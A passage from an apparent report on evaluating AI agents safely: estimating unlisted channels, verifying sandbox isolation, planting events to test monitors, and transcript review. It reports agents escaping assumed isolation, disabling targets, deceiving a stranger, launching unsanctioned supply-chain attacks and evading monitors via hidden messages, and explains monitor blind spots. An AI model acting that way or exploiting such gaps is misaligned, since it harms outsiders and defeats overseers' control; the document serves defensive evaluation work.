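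Gligor also rules out undocumented, ad hoc searches that an outside evaluator can't repeat. A list of channels for an AI test would be more credible if it described the search procedure, because a reviewer could then repeat the procedure on a few resources and check whether the marks match. However, a detailed manual analysis of one Unix-based system took two programmer-years, and test harnesses can change much faster than that.

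### Starting from unsafe actions

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a safety engineering method used in aviation, cars and railways. The analyst first names the losses that people want to avoid and the hazards, or dangerous states of the system, that could lead to them. The analyst then draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what commands each part of the system and what feedback comes back. For every command, the analyst then asks how it could be unsafe and what could cause that.

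For the coding agent, one loss would be a published score that misleads its readers, and one hazard would be a run that starts with data from an earlier run. The harness is supposed to prevent this with a command that resets the machine. STPA has four standard questions about such a command:

| Question | Possible answer for the reset |
|---|---|
| What if nobody gives the command? | A run crashes, and the harness starts the next one without a reset |
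| What if the command is given but is itself unsafe? | The reset clears the workspace and leaves the package cache |
| What if it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order? | The reset finishes before a background program saves its last file |
| What if it lasts too long or stops too soon? | The harness cuts off a slow reset halfway |

One place the analyst looks for causes is the "process model", a controller's representation of the thing it controls. Here, the harness may record a machine as clean because it sent the reset command, although nothing checked whether the reset worked. This is the same gap as the one between the assumed and actual sets of channels, and STPA makes looking for it a routine step.

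*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applied the method to a published sketch of a safety case for an AI agent working inside a company. Mylius questioned, among other assumptions, whether resetting the agent's memory removes everything it has stored and whether the agent will use file storage only for its task. Mylius also reviewed the safety frameworks of several AI companies, which described workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts but no systematic method for finding hazards.

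This demonstrates the method but does not test it. The original sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, and no second team spent the same time using a different method for comparison. Mylius accepts that other systematic approaches might reach similar results, and recommends a trial on a real system with information from its developers. To show the effort involved, Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. They found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

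Doshi and colleagues use STPA to write rules for agents with tools. Their example is a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send emails. A user books a medical appointment that clashes with a meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the user's colleagues, revealing what the appointment is for. All the tools work correctly, and nobody attacks the system.

To anticipate such a case, Doshi and colleagues list the people affected and what each of them values, then treat harm to any of those values as a loss to prevent. The user values privacy, so notifications must leave out private details. The other people at the meeting value timely news, so the agent must promptly tell everyone about a change. The researchers then turn these requirements into precise rules about where data may go and which tool calls must follow one another. In a formal model of the calendar agent,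 a program searched all sequences of steps up to a fixed length and found no violations once the rules were in force. This result depends on the data and tools being labeled correctly. The researchers deliberately chose an agent with one narrow job because it is hard to state precise requirements for a general-purpose agent, and a coding agent that can run any command is much closer to a general-purpose agent.

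AI models can do some of the analysis, which Mylius suggests would make it easier to repeat. But *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to AI-assisted tools for finding hazards, and the problems it identifies in them include an unlogged call to a model. Evaluators who use an AI tool to list the channels in a test should also list the tool's own connections and records.

### What each method misses

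The matrix works best for finding ordinary objects that nobody thinks of as part of the experiment. An analyst who goes through everything on the machine will eventually reach the clipboard, but an STPA analyst may never consider it, because no part of the harness sends it commands and it may not be in the control diagram.

STPA is better than a matrix at finding things that fail to happen. If the calendar agent forgets to notify someone, no information flows, so there is nothing to mark in a matrix. STPA also makes the analyst question safeguards that everyone believes are working. If Anthropic's staff had filled in a matrix for their cyber tests based on the prompt's statement that there was no internet access, they would have left the outside-world column blank. An STPA analyst would have had to ask what would happen if the isolation were missing, and might then have asked how anyone would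 know.

In the UK institute's tests, a matrix would have recorded downloading a tool and deceiving a stranger identically. Starting from possible harm to outsiders might have shown the difference. This is easy to say in hindsight, though, and an analyst in early 2026 might have judged such behaviour too unlikely to list.

Both methods depend on the analyst's initial description of the system. The coding agent's matrix shows that the grader's results can reach a later run, but not that those results depend on the hidden tests, because the hidden tests have no row. Neither method reveals a message hidden in the agent's notes, because it would look like an intended flow in a matrix and like normal output in a control diagram. The list also needs to cover channels that an agent could open during a run.

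The two methods tend to miss different channels, so it makes sense to have separate people use each one and then compare their lists. The overlap can also give a rough idea of how many channels both methods missed.

### Estimating how many channels are missing

Capture–recapture can be used to estimate how many channels a list has missed. Biologists use this method to estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Petersson, Thelin and colleagues, 2004) traces its use for estimating undiscovered software faults to 1992.

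Suppose one team finds 12 channels, another independently finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second team found 6 of the first team's 12, so it seems to find about half of what there is. If its 10 channels are half of the total, the total is 20:

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Here n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists and m is the number of channels on both. Together the teams know of 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 channels, so about 4 are missing.

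The estimate is very uncertain because the numbers are so small. Chapman's formula, a common correction for small samples, is (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, which gives 19.4. The usual 95% interval runs from below 16 to about 25, but the total can't be below 16 because the teams have already found that many channels. The data are therefore compatible with anything from no missing channels to about nine, even if every assumption behind the formula holds.

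The teams also have to agree on what counts as the same channel. If one writes "temporary folder" and the other writes "shared disk" for the same channel, and nobody notices, the overlap falls from 6 to 5 and the estimate rises to 24. False entries can also raise the estimate. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), a study of references within a computer-checked proof, gives the arithmetic for when one list is complete. If half the entries on the other list are wrong, the estimate is twice the true total.

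A more dangerous error arises when some channels are much harder to find than others. Suppose a test has 40 channels. Ten are obvious, and each team has a 90% chance of finding each of them. The other 30 are obscure, and each team has only a 10% chance of finding each one. On average, each team will find 12 channels, and about 8.4 of these will be on both lists. The formula then estimates a total of about 17, which implies that the teams have missed only one or two channels when they have actually missed about 24. This can happen even if the teams work independently. Channels that neither team could ever find don't affect the estimate.

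Experience with software suggests that capture-recapture usually underestimates how many faults remain. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, attribute this to software work not fully meeting the method's assumptions. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* (1997) found that the underestimates were substantial and that no version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. Those inspectors were individuals looking for faults in documents, so the threshold may be different for teams looking for channels. Still, two lists are probably too few for a reliable total. A large estimate is a good reason to keep looking, but because the method tends to underestimate, teams have little reason to stop when the estimate is small.

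### When the logs share a blind spot

Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used capture–recapture on a related problem where the answers could be checked. Theodoro replayed recorded agent sessions on a test system whose logging components sometimes failed. Several incomplete logs recorded the actions, and a separate program kept the true count. The method's 95% interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro excluded another 23 of the 300 planned runs for technical faults, mostly late calls. Counting all 23 as failures lowers the success rate from 97% to 90%.

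The good result depended on comparing different kinds of evidence. Two of the logs recorded actions as they happened, and both lost records when their relays failed together. The third source was the state of the environment at the end of the run, which a relay failure could not affect. When Theodoro used only the first two logs, the interval contained the true count in 10 of the 277 runs. Those logs agreed closely because they had lost the same records, and the formula estimates that few records are missing when logs agree closely.

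In another experiment, agents could use a tool that carried out many actions in one call, and no log listed those actions individually. The interval then contained the true count 76% of the time, compared with 95% in runs without the tool. Nothing in the output revealed the problem. Theodoro concludes that people have to review how the system is built to check whether the conditions for a reliable estimate hold, because they can't tell from the estimate itself.

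These experiments counted actions, not channels, and the successful result comes from a single test system. But they suggest how to choose the teams. Two teams that read the same documentation and use the same checklist are like the two logs with failing relays. It would be better for one team to work from the source code and the other from records of what the machine did.

### Estimating how often a run uses an unseen channel

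Even if evaluators know how many channels are missing, they don't know how much those channels matter. Four unlisted channels could turn up in half of all runs or in almost none. Good–Turing estimation uses the channels that evaluators have seen only once to estimate how often the unlisted ones turn up.

Suppose evaluators examine 1,000 runs and note which channels each one used. Most of the channels appear many times, but 5 appear in exactly one run each. The estimated chance that the next run will use a channel nobody has seen yet is:

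5 / 1,000 = 0.5%

We can see why by setting aside one of the 1,000 runs at random and treating it as the next run. If the 5 rare channels each appeared in a different run, there is a 5 in 1,000 chance of picking a run with a channel that no other run used.

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied this idea from ecology to software testing, treating each test input as an animal caught in a forest and each program behaviour as a species. In trials on six programs, the estimates had reasonably low bias and became more accurate with more testing. Böhme uses a separate model when one input can show several behaviours. AI runs need that model too, because a run usually involves more than one channel. The 0.5% then means an expected 0.005 new channels per run, so the chance of seeing at least one new channel in a run is at most 0.5%.

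If the assumed set consists of the channels seen so far, this figure can replace w in the earlier calculation of overall risk, where w is the share of runs outside that set. With a limit of 0.3% for harm inside the set, the overall limit is about 0.8%.

This estimate is uncertain because it depends on only five observations. If that count varies as random counts of rare events usually do, a rough 95% range for the estimate is 0.2% to 1.2%. A mathematical guarantee that holds for any pattern of use is far weaker. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) applies Good–Turing estimation to rare facts in training data, and its formula gives a margin of about 16 percentage points for 1,000 independent samples. The real error is probably much smaller, but evaluators can't prove that from the sample alone.

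Evaluators may still know very little about a channel after seeing it used once or twice. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends Good–Turing estimation to cover situations that a system has met too rarely for anyone to judge its reliability in them. For the coding agent, evaluators could set a minimum of, say, 20 runs per channel and estimate the probability that the next run will use a channel below that minimum.

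Shared blind spots also affect this estimate. A channel that leaves no trace in the transcripts or other records has a count of zero even if every run uses it, so it adds nothing to the number of channels seen once. Links between runs cause a different error. Suppose one agent discovers a rare channel and leaves a note about it, and 40 later agents read the note and use the channel. The evaluators will count the channel as common, although only one agent found it independently. This lowers the number of channels seen once, so the estimate is too low.

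### Why a new model needs a new estimate

The Good–Turing estimate assumes that the next run comes from the same source as the earlier ones. A different model breaks this assumption, even on an identical machine. The 1,000 old runs show only which channels the old model tended to use. Evaluators can keep the old list, but they have to start the count again. A new prompt, tool or type of task can also break the assumption.

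Capture–recapture has a similar weakness, because it assumes that both teams are searching a fixed set. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes how two teams looking for security flaws can use it, and notes that the estimate applies to code that isn't changing. If developers add new flaws faster than they fix old ones, the estimate soon stops being useful. A test harness that changes every week has the same problem. A new model can make the old estimate obsolete even if nobody changes the harness, because both teams will have left out channels they thought no model could use.

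## How to check the list and keep it current

A list of channels records what the people who wrote it believe about a test, and they usually base some of those beliefs on documents such as the prompt, the harness's manual or a contract with the company that runs the machines. A statement in one of these documents can be sincere and still be no evidence that a channel is closed. Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access because the company believed this, and the prompts would have contained the same sentence whether the connection was open or closed.

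Evaluators can learn more about whether a machine is offline by testing its connection than by reading the prompt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 5% chance that a supposedly offline machine has a working connection. Reading the prompt leaves that chance at 5%. If evaluators try to connect, using a test that misses an open connection 1 time in 50, and find nothing, the chance falls to about 0.1%.

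A contract is slightly better evidence of isolation than a prompt, because a partner that has promised to isolate its machines has a reason to do so. But a contract can't expose a mistake that neither side knows about, and each side may assume that the other has checked. Telling a model not to use the internet doesn't block its access. ASD's *Securing AI testing environments* (November 2026) cautions against relying solely on prompts or on a model's built-in safeguards.

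### Testing every path before the run

Evaluators should try to connect from inside the sandbox, with the agent's own tools and user account, because the network rules may differ for an engineer's laptop. For the coding agent, they would try a public website, the site that hosts the published fix, other containers on the local network, and anything the documentation search tool can reach.

Anthropic now asks its testing partners to allow only one outside connection, to the model's API, and to keep the API keys outside the test environment. Even this connection can let the model search the web, because some providers offer web search that runs on their own servers. Blocking the test machine's network would not stop such a search, so evaluators also have to turn it off in their requests to the model.

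A failed connection is convincing evidence that a channel is closed only if the test can succeed when the channel is open. Lu's check partly addresses this by comparing each attempt with an independent record of network traffic. Evaluators can also run the same script on a machine they know is online. If it reports no connection there, the script is broken.

If the harness creates a new machine for every run, testing a few of them is not enough. If evaluators check 30 of 1,000 machines and find none online, up to about 10% could still be online, by the rule of three. The harness can more simply try to connect at the start of each run and stop the run if it succeeds. Anthropic asks for verification before each evaluation, but one evaluation may include many runs.

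People mostly test the paths they have already listed. To find others, Anthropic asks partners to have the model being tested look for weaknesses in the sandbox's configuration and then try to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. The partners run this test without internet access, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox.

Anthropic recommends doing this at length, because an evaluation can involve thousands of runs. If a model would find a particular weakness in 1 run out of 1,000, 20 trial runs have a 2% chance of revealing it, while an evaluation of 5,000 runs has a 99% chance of including at least one in which the model finds it.

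Evaluators also need to know what information reaches the agent. In April 2026, AISI described putting OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform to see what the agent could learn about its surroundings. Despite some countermeasures, the agent worked out which organisation ran the sandbox, who one of its operators probably was, and when some of AISI's research had taken place. An agent can learn such things without sending anything out, so a test of outgoing connections alone could miss them.

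These checks compare the machine with the list, so they can't show whether the listed channels are safe to leave open. On 7 July 2026, AISI published an exercise in which leading models searched its platform for misconfigurations. Three weeks later, it discovered misconduct by its agents on the live internet. A search for misconfigurations could hardly have prevented that, because AISI had opened the connection on purpose.

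### Confirming that the task can be solved

Anthropic also asks its partners to confirm that each challenge is solvable in principle, because agents often look for other routes when a target is offline. Evaluators can do this by running a known solution through the harness and grader the agent will face. They should run it after closing the channels, since closing one may break the task. For the coding agent, they would apply the maintainers' fix and run the hidden tests offline. If the tests fail, they may depend on a package the machine can no longer download.

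Checking the target once at the start isn't enough for a long run. The target of Anthropic's research model shut down after 24 hours, and the early version of Opus 4.6 disabled its own target. The harness therefore has to check at intervals that the target is still available, and the model needs a working command for ending the task.

Old scores can help evaluators decide which tasks to inspect first. In the airline test, Kirgis and colleagues began with tasks that agents solved less than 5% of the time and those where more capable agents failed relatively often. Nine of the 25 faulty tasks they found had answer keys that conflicted with the airline's policy, and eight had ambiguous instructions. This approach finds tasks that agents often fail because the task is faulty, but it would miss a task that gives away its answer, because agents would usually solve it.

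### Planting known events

Evaluators can test whether a monitor covers the right events and whether its alerts lead to timely action by planting harmless events that it should report. In the coding test, a scripted run might open a decoy file marked as off limits, or try to contact a server that the evaluators own. The evaluators would then record how many alerts reached a person and how long they took to arrive. The staff on duty shouldn't know when to expect an event, because they would probably respond faster than usual if they did.

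Evaluators need a monitor to report all 59 of 59 planted events to show with 95% confidence that it reports at least 95% of such events, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. That is far more than the five transcripts Anthropic's staff planted in a day's traffic. Evaluators also need a separate set of 59 events for each channel, or 590 for ten channels, because success with files is no evidence about network traffic.

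Far fewer planted events are enough to show that a monitor is switched on. During the eleven months when Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers did not run on its contractors' chats, one planted chat a week would probably have exposed the gap early. But evaluators can plant events only in channels they know about, so even if the monitors catch every planted event, an unwatched channel may still be missing from the list.

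### Watching the run

A live monitor can check the evaluators' assumptions as well as the agent's conduct. If a machine is supposed to be offline, any outside connection is a reason to stop the run, and nobody has to judge the agent's intent. The classifier Anthropic built after its incidents looks for both unexpected internet access and attempts to escape.

This simple alarm wouldn't have worked in AISI's test, where agents were allowed to use the internet and a monitor would have had to distinguish acceptable uses from unacceptable ones. Anthropic now asks partners to give their monitors the exercise's permitted targets, permitted actions and network boundaries. The monitor should track the model's reasoning, actions and network activity, and a violation should end the exercise and alert a person.

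The network record should come from equipment that the agent can't control. It is then a different kind of evidence from the transcript, like the final state of the environment in Theodoro's experiments. If a connection appears in the network record but not in the transcript, the transcript has a gap that rereading it would not reveal.

### What CAISI's reviewers look for

CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes the system behind the agency's cheating figures. Three AI models read each transcript with a rubric that lists the known ways to cheat on that test, examples of what does and doesn't count, and a category for anything else. They also receive the original score and the intended solution. For each suspected case, a model gives a confidence score from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. CAISI reported cases with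 an average confidence score of at least 5.

Averaging makes the result less dependent on one reviewer's mistake, but it can suppress a correct warning. Scores of 8, 5 and 3 average 5.3, so CAISI would report the case. Scores of 10, 2 and 2 average 4.7, so it would not, even if the first reviewer was right. The system is therefore most likely to miss subtle cases that only one model detects.

CAISI found it useful to start with overzealous reviewers, for instance by having them flag every internet search, and then refine the rubric as people checked the flags. The reviewers had trouble telling from a transcript whether the model had solved the task. They also wrongly flagged solutions as unintended, especially in hacking challenges, until CAISI gave them the intended solutions. Clearer rules in the agent's own prompt also reduced false alarms. CAISI presents these as lessons from experience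 and doesn't give error rates, so other evaluators can't tell how much each change would help them.

People who check only the flagged transcripts can't learn how many cases the tool missed, so they also have to read a random sample of the rest. If 300 randomly chosen unflagged transcripts contain no cheating, the rate among all unflagged transcripts is probably below 1%. That could still mean as many as 1,000 missed cases in a collection of 100,000, so a sample of this size is enough to correct an average score but not to rule out a rare and serious event.

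### AISI's study of 6,390 transcripts

In a case study by AISI, nine models from two developers each made ten attempts at each of 71 private hacking tasks, producing 6,390 transcripts. In the headline result, the newest model from each developer solved 55% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts. AISI wanted to know whether such figures reflected what the models could do.

Staff first read a sample of failed transcripts from ten tasks. They then measured the length and composition of all the transcripts, and used keyword searches and another language model to look for particular behaviours.

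Transcript lengths helped reveal the most serious fault. About 30% of one model's transcripts ran to roughly 800 messages, and 95% of the model's messages in them were variants of a refusal. It typically sent these refusals through the answer-submission tool, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. AISI concluded that it could not say whether the model could solve tasks it had not attempted.

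How much refusals lower a score depends on how they are spread across tasks. Suppose a model succeeds in 20% of genuine attempts at a task. It has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten genuine attempts and a 79% chance in seven, so refusing three of the ten lowers its expected score relatively little. If it refuses all ten, it scores zero on that task regardless of its ability. AISI's model may have been closer to the second case. On seven of ten tasks that no model solved, it hardly used the two tools it needed for most of the work.

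AISI also found that two models from one developer barely used their extended reasoning, although staff had set it to "high". An evaluator who reported the setting would have described a resource that the models mostly did not use.

AISI scanned only some of the transcripts, using a language model that read one message at a time and did not see tool calls or written reasoning. For readability, AISI treated the model's labels as accurate, and it had no strict protocol for the manual reading. The figures for subtler behaviours are therefore uncertain, but the refusals are well established because both the transcript lengths and a keyword search revealed them. The models in the study came out between February 2024 and May 2025, so the study is more useful as a guide to method than as evidence about current models.

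### Whether evaluators need to read the logs

Kirgis and colleagues argue that credible evaluation of agents requires analysis of logs that record their inputs, steps and outputs. Two agents can reach the same outcome in ways that have very different implications for safety. Evaluators also can't prevent every shortcut by designing better tests, because capable agents will find some that nobody foresaw.

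Their airline study offers some evidence for this. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the airline's policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had roughly equal scores on the test, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in, a difference that a company comparing only their scores would have missed.

One objection to AI reviewers is that they are expensive and reintroduce the same reliability problems. Kirgis and colleagues reply that recognising a specific behaviour in a finished transcript is much easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps. They also think that reading a few logs closely yields more information than paying for extra runs. Their reply is convincing for visible behaviour, such as downloading a published fix, but less convincing for information hidden in ordinary wording, where a reviewer may not know what to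 look for.

The argument also doesn't establish that logs are sufficient, and Kirgis and colleagues don't claim that it does. One of their principles is that the harness must not leave out significant parts of the agent's activity. A better reviewer can't make up for such omissions. They also advise comparing a reviewer's labels with human judgements on transcripts not used to develop the rubric, which AISI's early study did not do.

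Evaluators have since begun to standardise these methods. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes a joint paper with UK AISI and others that covers each step, from preparing the logs to designing and validating the scanner. But people still have to act on what a scanner finds. Anthropic found that staff had sometimes dismissed warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, so those environments stayed in use longer.

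### Security changes after the 2026 incidents

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after its July incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) reports that the institute had tightened internet access controls, introduced real-time monitoring, and reassessed the design of its evaluations and their environments. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre supported the work. AISI then resumed most evaluation activity, though it described this as the end of a first phase.

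The reassessment of design would be the hardest of these changes for outsiders to verify. An engineer can test whether a network block works, but has no equally direct way to test a judgement about what an agent might do with a permitted connection.

Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to its new practices on isolation, validation, scope and live monitoring. It resumed outside cyber evaluations on that basis and follows the same practices itself. Offline testing is now the default. If an evaluation of a pre-release model needs the internet, Anthropic and the evaluator must first determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of scope.

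A partner's commitment would be stronger evidence if the partner also supplied the results of each connection test, but Anthropic's published practices don't specify who should see those results. The practices apply in full only to cyber-related evaluations. Claude's misuse of web access in other evaluations and internal work, which Anthropic disclosed in October, suggests that the same checks are needed elsewhere. Anthropic plans to extend its guidance beyond evaluations.

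*Securing AI testing environments* is written mainly for senior leaders, who can refuse to authorise a test. ASD advises them to have staff work out how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access. This addresses the problem at AISI, where the list included the connection but omitted some of its uses. ASD also recommends limited permissions and short-lived credentials that staff can revoke quickly, so a password an agent finds during a run soon stops working.

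Staff should also test their emergency shutdown procedures. Otherwise they are making another assumption about the environment, that shutdown works, and may not discover a failure until an agent is already acting against someone outside.

### What isolation costs in realism

Strict isolation can make a test less realistic. A real attacker has internet access, and AISI had connected its agents to the internet to mirror an attacker's tools. CAISI accepts that, for some tasks, full access may be the most realistic way to measure the upper limit of a model's abilities. Isolation protects outsiders during the test, but it also makes a developer's conclusion less reliable if the developer uses a low offline score to argue that a model is too weak to be dangerous.

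Evaluators can recover some of the lost realism without opening the connection. CAISI found that agents used the internet mostly to install software, so a local copy of a software registry would meet much of that need. If evaluators freeze the copy at the date of the code under repair, it won't contain later versions that include the fix. Mythos 5 published to a real registry, and evaluators can prevent this by making the local copy read-only. But an agent that has to research an unfamiliar target would still need the live web.

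Another option is to do most runs offline and a few online, but keeping the number small does not make the online runs safe. Misconduct occurred in 10 of AISI's 122 runs, and at that rate 20 runs would have about an 82% chance of including at least one case. This estimate is rough because most of the misconduct came from one model and some runs influenced others, but it supports Anthropic's condition that evaluators allow internet access only if they can detect and stop an out-of-scope run.

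Anthropic called in July for a broader discussion of how to weigh realism against risk. The objection that isolated tests are unrealistic is a good reason not to treat an offline score as a forecast of what a connected agent will do. It is a weaker reason to give the model a connection during tests, because evaluators can report the score as a likely underestimate and look for other evidence about the difference. A developer whose safety case depends on the model being too weak to cause serious harm would then have to leave a margin for what the model could do online.

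### An entry for "no internet access"

An assumption register is a dated list of the assumptions a result depends on, with the evidence for each. *Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that regulation based on AI evaluations can be effective only if evaluators make their assumptions explicit. Evaluators of an existing model first assess the ways it could cause harm, then design tasks to stand in for those harms, so even a well-run test can mislead if they left out a threat in the first step.

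For the coding agent, an entry on internet access might look like this, with invented details.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption | The agent cannot reach the internet during a run |
| Result it supports | The agent passed 60 of 100 runs offline |
| Evidence | Connection attempts failed in every sandbox, and the same script worked on an online machine. The network record contains only traffic to the model's API. The provider's web search was off |
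| Not covered | Software already in the package cache |
| Date of check | 1 December 2026 |
| Checked by | A network engineer who did not build the sandbox |
| New check if | Anyone changes the model, tools, harness, machine image, network rules or testing partner, or another evaluator reports a similar fault |
| Expires | 1 March 2027, even if nothing has changed |
| If it proves false | Withdraw the score, search the network records for outside activity, and repeat the runs |

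The evidence has to be specific enough for someone else to repeat the check. "Confirmed with partner" would only record another belief. The "not covered" row matters because the agent could still find the published fix in the cache, even on a completely offline machine, so that possibility needs its own entry.

Each entry also needs one person responsible for the check. Otherwise, two companies working together can each leave it to the other. A register can't include a channel nobody has thought of, but it can record any estimate of how many channels are missing and how the estimate was made.

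A team that tried to document every assumption would never finish, so it could start with those that would reverse the result if they were false. For a control result, these would include the assumption that the monitor sees every sub-agent. The team can leave out details that don't affect the result, such as the colour scheme of the agent's text editor.

### Doubts that would defeat a safety case

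A safety case connects a main claim, such as "this system cannot cause severe harm", to narrower claims and the evidence for them. Each connection depends on assumptions. In the coding test, the step from "the agent passed 60 of 100 runs" to "the agent can repair these programs unaided" depends on the entry about internet access. Citing that entry in the safety case lets readers see which claims would fail if the entry were wrong.

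Safety engineers call a reason for doubting such a step a defeater. Some defeaters are reasons to think that a claim is false. If the claim is that the agent was offline, traffic to an outside website in the network record is a defeater of this kind. Others undermine the evidence without showing that the claim is false. For example, the engineer may have tested the connection on an old machine image that the agent never used. The agent may still have been offline, but nobody can rely on that claim until someone repeats the test on the image the agent did use.

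Developers can look for defeaters themselves and record how they answered each one. Unanswered defeaters should stay in the safety case, where a reviewer can judge how serious they are. Deleting them would make the argument look stronger than the evidence justifies.

A safety case can also fail because the system has changed since the test. A company can add web search to the coding agent without retraining the model, so a company that reviews only new models would miss the change. Sharkey and colleagues at Apollo Research recommend auditing every new affordance, which would catch it. Auditing before the change would also give the company a chance to decide which old results still apply.

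### Why assumptions need expiry dates

UK AISI was right about its network throughout, but it says it was too slow to revisit a risk judgement it had made for earlier models.

A rule to check again when a stronger model arrives would have covered this case, but someone would still have had to connect the new model with the old judgement. That is easy to overlook at an institute that routinely tests new models. If nobody acts, a permission with an expiry date lapses until someone renews it, instead of continuing.

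There is no established interval for renewing these assumptions. AISI reports that, in its narrow set of cyber tests, the length of the tasks models can complete by themselves has been doubling every few months. This suggests that assumptions about what an agent can reach should be renewed after months, not years. An assumption that a machine has no network hardware could reasonably go longer without renewal, since it doesn't depend on the agent's skill.

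Evaluators need new evidence before applying a judgement about an earlier model to a new one, which may behave better or worse. In Anthropic's simulation, its two newer models caused severe harm much less often than Mythos 5. AISI found the opposite trend at OpenAI. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks through software that others rely on) more often than the company's previous models.

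Assumptions about monitors also go out of date. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. A detection rate measured on last year's model may therefore be too high for this year's, even if the monitor hasn't changed. Once an entry expires, people should repeat the check before basing a new decision on it, although the old result may have been correct.

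### What embedded evaluators can and cannot check

Outside evaluators typically get limited access to a model, limited technical information and little time, which makes them more likely to miss a danger. An embedded evaluator works inside the company with access closer to an employee's, and can read the harness's code, repeat a connection test, choose which transcripts to examine and ask staff how they know that an entry in the register is true. Barrett and colleagues, working from outside, could not establish which tools and memory DeepMind's system would have in deployment, but an embedded evaluator could probably have found out by asking.

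METR's work with Anthropic has already shown some of the benefits. A METR staff member found a weakness in one of the company's monitors. METR's request for evidence also led Anthropic's staff to the fourth incident, and so exposed a gap in the company's search before METR had reviewed anything.

An evaluator embedded at a company may not have access to its partners. Irregular built the environments where Anthropic's four incidents took place, so an evaluator working only at Anthropic might have seen the same mistaken description of the network that the staff saw. Embedded evaluators also can't review activity that nobody recorded, and their agreement with the company may exclude some systems.

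Outside evaluators can share the company's blind spots too, particularly if they rely on its documentation and logs. Their evidence would be more independent if they ran their own connection tests and collected their own network records. Readers outside the company depend on what the evaluators are free to publish, so a veto like the one Anthropic held over METR's October review could keep a failed check from the public.
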